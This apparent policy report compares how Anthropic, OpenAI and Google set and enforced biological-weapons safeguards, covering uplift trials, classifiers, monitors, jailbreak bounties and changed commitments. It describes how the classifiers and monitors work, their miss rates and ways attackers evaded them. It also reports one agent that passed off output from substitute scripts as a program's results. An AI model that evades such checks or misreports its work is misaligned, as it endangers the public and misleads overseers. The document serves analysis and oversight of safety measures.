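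The control group scored 25 percent on average, and the participants with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic divided the second figure by the first to get an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable with groups this small. Anthropic reported a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both averages, and if the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.8.

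The upper threshold was less useful. The trial could stop Anthropic from clearing a model, but it could hardly have shown that one was dangerous, because the control group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach unless it meant a score of 80 percent, because participants could gain at most 75 points over the control group.

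| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| First virology task | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% indicates ASL-3 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
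| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The two virology tasks tested whether the model, working as an agent with software tools, could complete a long process from design to laboratory protocol. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of them. On the knowledge questions it did no better than its predecessor, although Anthropic considered the human grading of those answers unreliable. A third virology test, which used images, was no longer informative because even Sonnet 3.7 scored above the human expert average.

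Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days, with and without safeguards. They wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase risk, with no numerical threshold to apply. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon but still made critical errors that would have caused many actors to fail. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic found no comparable jump in Sonnet 4 and did not apply ASL-3 to it. It also concluded that Opus 4 was far from the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programs.

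Every participant in the trial made at least one critical mistake, and even a good written plan is far from a working weapon. Three weeks after the release, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether such tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs. Anthropic conceded that it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world. The experts it surveyed generally thought hands-on laboratory skill was important, but some suspected that others overstate it as a barrier. Still, Anthropic had a kind of evidence that its competitors had not published. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a July 2025 tally of seven AI companies, lists a trial with human participants for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

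### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic calls its real-time filters Constitutional Classifiers because they are trained from a written set of rules, the constitution. Staff sort uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that may be legitimate but touch on weapons, and those that are clearly harmless. They use the rules to generate synthetic questions and answers of each kind, then train language models on these examples to block the prohibited kind and allow the rest. The classifiers can interrupt Claude mid-reply. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and drew on analysis by the US and British government institutes.

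Slower classifiers check conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer, but they can use more computing power and catch more because nobody is waiting for them. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often people get past the real-time filter and how often it blocks harmless work.

Anthropic pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the bounty as $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how many of the test questions the jailbreak works on and how good the answers are. If a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours to find one, the top reward comes to about $520 an hour. Anthropic also pays firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

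When a new jailbreak turns up, a language model writes many variations on it and Anthropic retrains the classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 earlier attack prompts, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though releasing it could take days. The retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. A biologist asking advanced questions might therefore have seen far more refusals than the average user.

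Anthropic offers exemptions to such customers. To qualify, an organization must have an established relationship with the company and pass checks on its legitimacy, security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic then lifts particular restrictions but keeps monitoring the account and can reimpose the filter.

Anthropic's more than 100 security controls include a two-person rule for access to the model weights. Access also requires a physical key and a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices block software not on an approved list. The most unusual measure is a set of limits on outbound data, which Anthropic called preliminary. As a hypothetical example, copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second would take a thief more than eleven days. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult,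 which implies that it had not yet done so in May 2025. It had 5.2 percent of its staff on security and related work, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range in its policy.

Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a whole field, because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It did not try to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide commonly available facts such as the formula for sarin. It acknowledged that its protections were weaker against attackers who need little guidance or who choose a kind of weapon it had not focused on. It also expected some universal jailbreaks to succeed, and estimated that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

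### How well the classifiers work

Before announcing the method in February 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, none of them found a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype also refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version refused an additional 0.38 percent of harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it increased the computing power needed by 23.7 percent and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

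Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. In this line of research, a language model grades each answer by comparing it with a list of points that a complete answer would contain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) sets out the grading instructions. An answer could pass with much of the detail missing, and participants tended to move on as soon as they had a passing answer.

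The classifiers Anthropic put on Opus 4 were smaller than the ones people had attacked in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. It warned that both changes might make them less robust. In automated tests, they blocked every question from an internal attack-planning trial and 99.7 percent of harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks. They blocked only 64.6 percent of a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge, but that set excluded the most dangerous material, so a perfect score would have meant blocking too much.

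Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak apparently got answers out of the model but made them much worse. However, with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the answers less.

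*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the latest published version of the classifiers. It reports that the first generation had a structural weakness, because it judged answers without reference to the questions. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer to look innocent on its own. The replacement, called the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the question. This took about 50 percent more compute, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes about a tenth of it to a better one. The first stage can be oversensitive because it never refuses anything itself.

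In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. For each token (a word or part of one) the basic probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, a is the list of Claude's internal activations at that point, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training the researchers average w · a + b over several neighboring tokens, so that one odd word does not condemn a whole answer. The probe costs almost nothing because Claude has to compute a anyway.

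The table gives the results reported by Cunningham and colleagues. In it, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | False alarms | Computing cost | Result of human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, tested again | Set to 0.1% on a public collection of chats | Baseline | 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries |
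| Exchange classifier | Same setting | About 50% above the first generation | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | Same setting for the second stage | 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probes | 0.05% of real traffic | More than 40 times lower than the exchange classifier | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |

If the first generation added 23.7 percent to computing costs and the two sets of measurements are comparable, the final system adds a little under 1 percent (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40). False alarms fell from about one request in 260 to one in 2,000. Anthropic measured the latter rate by running the classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything.

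The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, attackers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The evidence for the two-stage system is stronger, because attackers found five vulnerabilities where the old rate predicts ten or eleven. But experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, so the findings of government testers, who broke the Opus 4 classifiers in 2025, remain a useful check on the company's figures.

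### The promises Anthropic changed

The amendment of May 14, 2025 (version 2.2 of the policy) removed "sophisticated" insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must withstand. The standard still covers criminals, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. The exclusion is broader than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because the policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It therefore excludes the people best placed to steal the weights. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who are employees without such access.

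Anthropic replied in the policy's changelog that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief who published them would give everyone permanent access to an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this possibility in its safeguards report and called it unlikely, partly because it expected to notice the copy and shut it down, which would be hard once the files had spread.

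The two-person rule covers these employees anyway, so Anthropic's security was better than the amended standard required. The amendment mainly reduced the security commitments that outsiders could hold the company to.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, raised a different complaint on the day of the release. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) charged that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had made the promise so that it would know the next danger signs before it needed them, but dropped it 52 days before the release, in version 2.1 of its policy. On its website, Anthropic summarized that version as "minor updates" and mentioned a new general commitment to reconsider its thresholds at each upgrade, but not the promise this replaced. It did disclose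 the removal in the policy's changelog, where it said that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the old promise would have added unnecessary complexity.

Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Both are right about the text. Anthropic had published the CBRN-4 threshold and tested Opus 4 for it, although it called its work on those threats preliminary. The policy still did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards, so if Opus 4 had crossed the higher threshold, outsiders would not have known what protections Anthropic was obliged to apply. One reader of the article wondered whether the company had technically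 broken the promise, since it had never declared that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3.

Lovely also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can change it without public scrutiny. Anthropic objected that it cannot change its commitments at will, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic has used this process often. It completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 (version 3.0), and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

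Another weakness, which attracted less attention, is that Anthropic decided how strict its own standard was shortly before judging whether it had met it. The policy requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In the safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, but rejected the stricter readings as disproportionately burdensome. Its interpretation may well strike the right balance.

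### Evidence about motive

Rising model capability explains the timing of the ASL-3 protections well. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 the same tests, under a rule that predated the federal turn toward deregulation, and applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4, which did much better.

Anthropic could have used the results to justify a different decision. The uplift was below its own acceptable limit, Opus 4 had no more knowledge of bioweapons than its predecessor, and every participant had made a critical mistake. Nobody outside the company had the power to overrule it. A footnote in its policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the threshold without comparable ones, though it would then have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic used neither argument. This suggests it acted out of conviction, though a company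 that markets itself as careful also has a commercial reason to be seen keeping its word.

No US law required the protections, and the EU's Code of Practice did not appear until July. But Anthropic had made part of the investment before federal policy changed. Its plans of October 2024 already included classifiers, monitoring and rapid response, and its researchers had finished the first classifier paper by January 2025. Federal requirements on AI models still seemed possible then, so a strategic company might have begun the same work. In the months after the revocation, Anthropic finished the system and accepted its running costs. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that the computing power that the first generation required and its refusal rate had limited its viability in deployment.

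The security measures are more ambiguous evidence of Anthropic's motives. The company put more than 5% of its staff on security work that outsiders can barely check, which suggests that it acted from conviction. Yet it chose to narrow its obligations in this same area, where a retreat would be hardest to notice in practice. Anthropic disclosed the change, and its argument about jailbreaks has some merit, but the change makes it harder to believe that concern alone motivated the security standard.

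As the classifiers have improved, they have also become weaker evidence that Anthropic takes the risk of bioweapons seriously. In 2025 they used a noticeable amount of extra computing power and annoyed some customers. If the 2026 figures hold in everyday use, the same protection takes about 1 percent more computing power and interrupts one request in 2,000. A company with little fear of bioweapons might accept that just to avoid a scandal.

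## OpenAI's High biological classification

On July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, it acted without proof that the model was dangerous. Three weeks later it also treated GPT-5 as High, although GPT-5 did about as well on biology tests as the earlier model o3, which OpenAI had kept below the threshold. Rising capability therefore explains OpenAI's decisions less well than Anthropic's.

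### The April 2025 framework

Both decisions followed from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised on April 15. A High model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model at the next level, Critical, could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human intervention if connected to laboratory equipment. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

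When OpenAI rates a model High in biology, it must apply stricter security controls during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, interprets the rule the same way. OpenAI's own staff could therefore use such a model without the misuse safeguards. The commentary also notes that the framework omits the details of the capability tests, so OpenAI has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as crossing the threshold.

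OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but these scores alone do not determine whether it has. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

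OpenAI also dropped its 2023 method of scoring a model again after adding safeguards, and now calls that method flawed. A model trained to refuse the test questions would pass even if a simple jailbreak could get around its refusals. Under the revised framework, OpenAI has to show that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that the people with access would not misuse it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But the framework sets no minimum detection rate for a monitor, and its lists of safeguards and tests are only examples.

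The revision also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a field where another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

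The reasoning behind the clause is that once one dangerous model is freely available, restricting another prevents less harm. But the clause could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor offers little reassurance if the competitor has no safeguards, because almost any filter would satisfy it. Anthropic's similar footnote was looser about timing, since it applied even when a competitor was only about to cross the threshold.

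Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much weight the group gave this risk. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's safeguards sufficient without any public adjustment.

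### From the June notice to ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI announced on June 18 that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability, it was already running early versions of the safeguards on o3. It argued that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The early start let staff find faults in the monitors and the human review process. OpenAI also took on some of the burden before its own framework, or any federal rule, required it to.

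ChatGPT agent, released 29 days later, could carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several minor improvements could together push a model over it. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might miss this.

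The improvement over o3 was small on most of the biology tests, as the table shows.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% on every stage | Above 20% on every stage | No baseline given |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | Above 40% | Average 40% |
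| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models tested, but below 42% | Below 42% | Median 42%; consensus 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above 63%, but no better than 80% | Same range | 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% |
| Ten advanced questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | 1.5 correct on average | No baseline given |

The virology test was of little use for this decision because even the older GPT-4o scored above the human average. On the protocol questions, a model with web access may find the published answer instead of working it out. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43 percent, just above the median expert. After OpenAI removed more of the contaminated results, o3's score fell below the expert median.

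SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the test that showed the clearest gain. It used only ten questions and chose ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favors any other model. Still, SecureBio plausibly explained the gain by saying that the agent did better than o3 on tasks where it could retrieve and combine many sources, and about as well on others. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

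The agent also had obvious limits. When SecureBio asked it to use a protein design program, it failed to install the program, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields. A beginner would still need laboratory skill and judgment, and some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

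That is serious help, but it is not a clear finding about novices. OpenAI could have defended keeping the agent below the threshold, as it had with o3.

### The safeguards around the agent

OpenAI and outside specialists mapped how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and marked the steps where a model could help most. They concluded that the attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. OpenAI also prepared for misuse by experts, although its definition of High concerns only novices.

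OpenAI sorts biological content into three kinds. The first is help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. The second is practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, which vaccine researchers also need. The third is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the AI agent to refuse the first kind and to withhold actionable detail on the second. On hard prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs, the trained model gave a safe answer 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High. On difficult prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.9 and 90.5 percent.

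A two-stage monitor is meant to catch the remaining unsafe answers. A fast classifier first flags exchanges that concern biology. A slower reasoning model then classifies their content and determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 for the first stage, meaning it caught 96 percent of the biology-related material in a test set modeled on real traffic. The second stage had a recall of 0.838 on harder examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Its precision was 0.647, so about a third of what it flagged in that set was acceptable. OpenAI tolerated these false alarms to miss less.

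If both recall figures applied to the same traffic and the two stages made independent errors, the monitor would catch

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

or about 80 percent of dangerous content. This is a pessimistic figure for ordinary use because the second test was deliberately hard, but it is a long way from the "near perfection" that Heidecke had called for a month earlier. He had also told Axios that human reviewers must quickly find whatever the automated systems miss.

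An imperfect monitor is more useful when an attacker needs a long period to succeed. If each dangerous answer independently had a 20 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance of ten all doing so would be about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because a method that defeats the monitor once will probably defeat it again. OpenAI therefore made preventing such jailbreaks the main aim of its work and offered selected researchers rewards for finding them.

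OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under new accounts. It tested its enforcement process on two days of traffic from its hired attackers, and staff found and banned everyone who had been active. These attackers were working continuously, though, and someone who asked one dangerous question a week among ordinary biology homework would be harder to find.

Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs made 179 submissions to OpenAI, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. The company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who evaded that monitoring might defeat the whole defense. It still found the agent more resistant to biological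 jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably.

OpenAI gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute early versions of the agent to attack, along with biological queries to use. The British institute also saw the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's content policy, which ordinary attackers would not have. Its testers began with o3 and older safeguards, and over four rounds they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. It published no biological findings from CAISI, so readers of the system card can judge the British work much better than the American.

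### GPT-5 and the decision to stay at High

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, fifteen days after the Action Plan, and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as still "on the cusp" of the threshold. OpenAI chose the rating mainly to prepare itself for later updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio's results support the description. The table gives average scores over ten runs, for the versions with ordinary safety training.

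| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| Advanced biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | Not given |

GPT-5 was slightly better than o3 on two of these tests and slightly worse on the other two. It also scored one percentage point higher than o3 on a new test that OpenAI based on 52 laboratory procedures that were not available online. These measured differences between the models were much smaller than the change in how OpenAI treated them.

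xAI's Grok 4 scored in the same range. If OpenAI had wanted to use its competitor clause, it could have started by investigating whether xAI's safeguards were comparable. But OpenAI did not rely on the clause when explaining why its safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were sufficient.

GPT-5 was the first model classified as High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. OpenAI cannot easily tell whether a suspicious request comes from such a company or from one of the company's users. It therefore introduced an identifier that companies can attach to each user, and reserved the right to withdraw access from companies that refuse to use it after repeated dangerous requests. OpenAI could hold back an answer until the monitor had finished checking it. It also screens the model's output to customers whose contracts forbid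 OpenAI to keep their data.

These measures cost more than a filter on a chat website because they affect businesses that could buy a model elsewhere. OpenAI adopted them after the federal reporting duty had ended and the White House had published a deregulatory plan, which makes political convenience alone a weaker explanation. But OpenAI had already built the monitors for ChatGPT agent, and keeping them was cheaper than developing them had been. The EU's Code of Practice had also appeared by then. Anthropic's earlier decision may also have mattered, because releasing a similar model with weaker protection would have embarrassed OpenAI.

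For GPT-5, OpenAI partly replaced outright refusals with what it calls safe completions. The model is meant to be as helpful as possible without giving dangerous detail, instead of answering or refusing based only on whether the user's intentions seem good. On the hard prompts from biosafety specialists, GPT-5's own answers were safe 92.1 percent of the time, up from 82.9 percent for o3. OpenAI kept the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT agent and did not retest it.

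OpenAI commissioned new attacks on the whole system. Nineteen biologists working through the API reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three of these produced specific information of practical use for a weapon and that the monitor would have blocked all three. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, fewer than 1 percent of 28,367 attempts succeeded against the model. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the system and found no method that got past every layer and still produced good answers.

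The British institute, again with inside knowledge, found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak when it published the system card on release day. The company argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. That may be true of the inventor, but someone copying a finished jailbreak has less need to experiment. OpenAI went ahead with the release, which showed that it could regard a risk as "sufficiently minimized" while a complete bypass remained open.

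CAISI also tested GPT-5's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and its safeguards, under what OpenAI described as a newly signed, updated agreement. OpenAI did not say what CAISI found in biology. The agreement is evidence that OpenAI continued to cooperate with the federal government after the reporting duty ended.

### Access for biologists and the current flagship

In July 2025 OpenAI was building a trusted access program for vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences. By August it had named the program the Life Science Research Special Access Program. Approved users would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the model would still refuse weapons work. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety, security and intended use.

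OpenAI later built a separate model for this market, GPT-Rosalind, which it introduced in April 2026 for biology, drug discovery and medical research, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Through Rosalind Biodefense, the company also sponsors access for trusted developers working on problems such as early outbreak detection, screening and epidemic modeling. The program could equally reflect concern for public health or a wish to keep scientific customers.

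OpenAI has also expanded the range of risks it covers on paper. The April 2025 framework moved nuclear and radiological threats out of the categories with binding thresholds, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. In its later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats all four CBRN fields as one category of systemic risk and lists the European Commission among its sources of input. This change fits the substitution explanation better than the High classifications do.

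OpenAI's attention shifted toward cybersecurity with its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated the model Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI released it two days later with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI rates each field separately, so the designation does not mean that Astra is Critical in biology.

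Astra's release is still relevant to biological weapons because it shows that OpenAI does not regard a Critical rating as a permanent bar. Under the April 2025 framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model in either field until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. If a later model could help experts create new pathogens, OpenAI could similarly write a stricter standard, judge that it had met that standard, and release the model.

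### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have much better evidence about OpenAI's filters than about its security. For High models, OpenAI requires encryption, strict access limits, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular third-party audits. It also committed to publicly summarizing the main audit findings. Yet its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 give nearly the same short description of how it protects the model weights. They list access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data, monitoring and internal security teams, but include no measurements or audit results.

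Publishing a full security plan would help thieves, so some secrecy is justified. OpenAI could still say who audited the controls, when, and whether the auditor found them adequate for a High model. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the company has met its own standard. Anthropic published far more detail about ASL-3, but outsiders have to take most of it on trust too.

NTI and FAR.AI praised OpenAI's defenses against misuse by customers, so their praise is not evidence about how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft. The public can see only a summary of the internal report on which the Safety Advisory Group based its approval.

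### What trials with novices found

OpenAI ran its own trial before releasing ChatGPT agent. It recruited people without a biosafety background, most importantly contractors trained in science or engineering fields other than biology. Each person took two 60-minute quizzes on making anthrax and the plant toxin abrin, one using ordinary resources such as search engines and the other with the agent also available.

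| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found no sign of one. A smaller benefit remains possible. If the groups are treated as independent, the figures for abrin are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

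The participants used the agent with its safeguards on. This is the right way to test whether the protected product would help a novice, but it doesn't show whether the model needed the protection. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial, who used a model without safeguards, gained far more. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but OpenAI's safeguards may explain its result better than any weakness of the model does. An hour is also too short to represent the weeks or months in OpenAI's own account of how an attack would happen. The company nevertheless cited the trial as evidence that users could not gradually extract dangerous information.

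A laboratory trial with 153 participants, published in February 2026, is a better test of whether novices can turn a model's advice into physical work. It found no significant difference on its main outcome. Another 2026 study tested novices on biology tasks they could complete at a computer.

Computer-based and laboratory tests can give different results even with equally good models. At a computer, a participant may get full credit by copying a correct answer from the model. In a laboratory, the same participant has to handle liquids accurately, keep samples free of contamination and notice when something looks wrong. A model can describe these skills, but the user still needs practice, and one mistake may ruin a week's work.

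Long procedures also make a real benefit harder to detect. Suppose a task has five steps and a model raises a novice's chance of completing each step from 60 to 70 percent. The chance of finishing the task would rise from about 8 percent (0.6⁵) to 17 percent (0.7⁵). In a trial that divided 153 people almost equally, about 6 would finish without the model and 13 with it. The model would have doubled the success rate, but the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

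The laboratory result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit to novices, but it does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter when the possible harm is thousands of deaths. The study used models from mid-2025, so it is relevant to OpenAI's decision that July. The company may well have applied the High safeguards before its models could do what the definition describes. It accepted that risk by acting as a precaution, and the main downsides of acting early were blocked answers and extra work for customers.

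Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are much weaker evidence about it. A newer model might give better instructions, recognize a failed experiment from a photograph or correct a novice's mistakes before they ruin the work. The work would still require hands-on skill, but a trial of mid-2025 models can't show how much of that difficulty a 2026 model removes.

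## Google, xAI, Meta and open-weight models

Google, xAI and Meta were freed from the same reporting duty as Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2025, and the same Action Plan followed in July. Their conduct therefore helps show whether stricter biological safeguards were common across the industry or limited to Anthropic and OpenAI. All three came to restrict help with biological weapons, but they differ in when they reported doing so, how extensive the protections are and how much outsiders can check. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, cannot enforce any safeguard after release.

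### Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that this appeared to violate safety promises Google had made to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and the documents were "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16, but it left the dangerous-capability results for a later report. Google eventually reported that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels. Until then, outsiders had to rely on Google's assurances. OpenAI had also been weeks late with the system card for Deep Research.

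Google documented its next major release much better. On August 1, nine days after the Action Plan, it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google's framework, which dates from May 2024, sets critical capability levels and a lower alert threshold for models that may be approaching one. A model reached the critical level for CBRN if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with someone working without generative AI.

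Fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, worked through attack scenarios with Deep Think. They estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process, although the model did not consistently get past every major bottleneck. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, and it could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Google published no figures from the expert survey, so readers can't compare the uplift with Anthropic's result for Opus 4. It also relied entirely on outside testers for open-ended chemical weapons tests.

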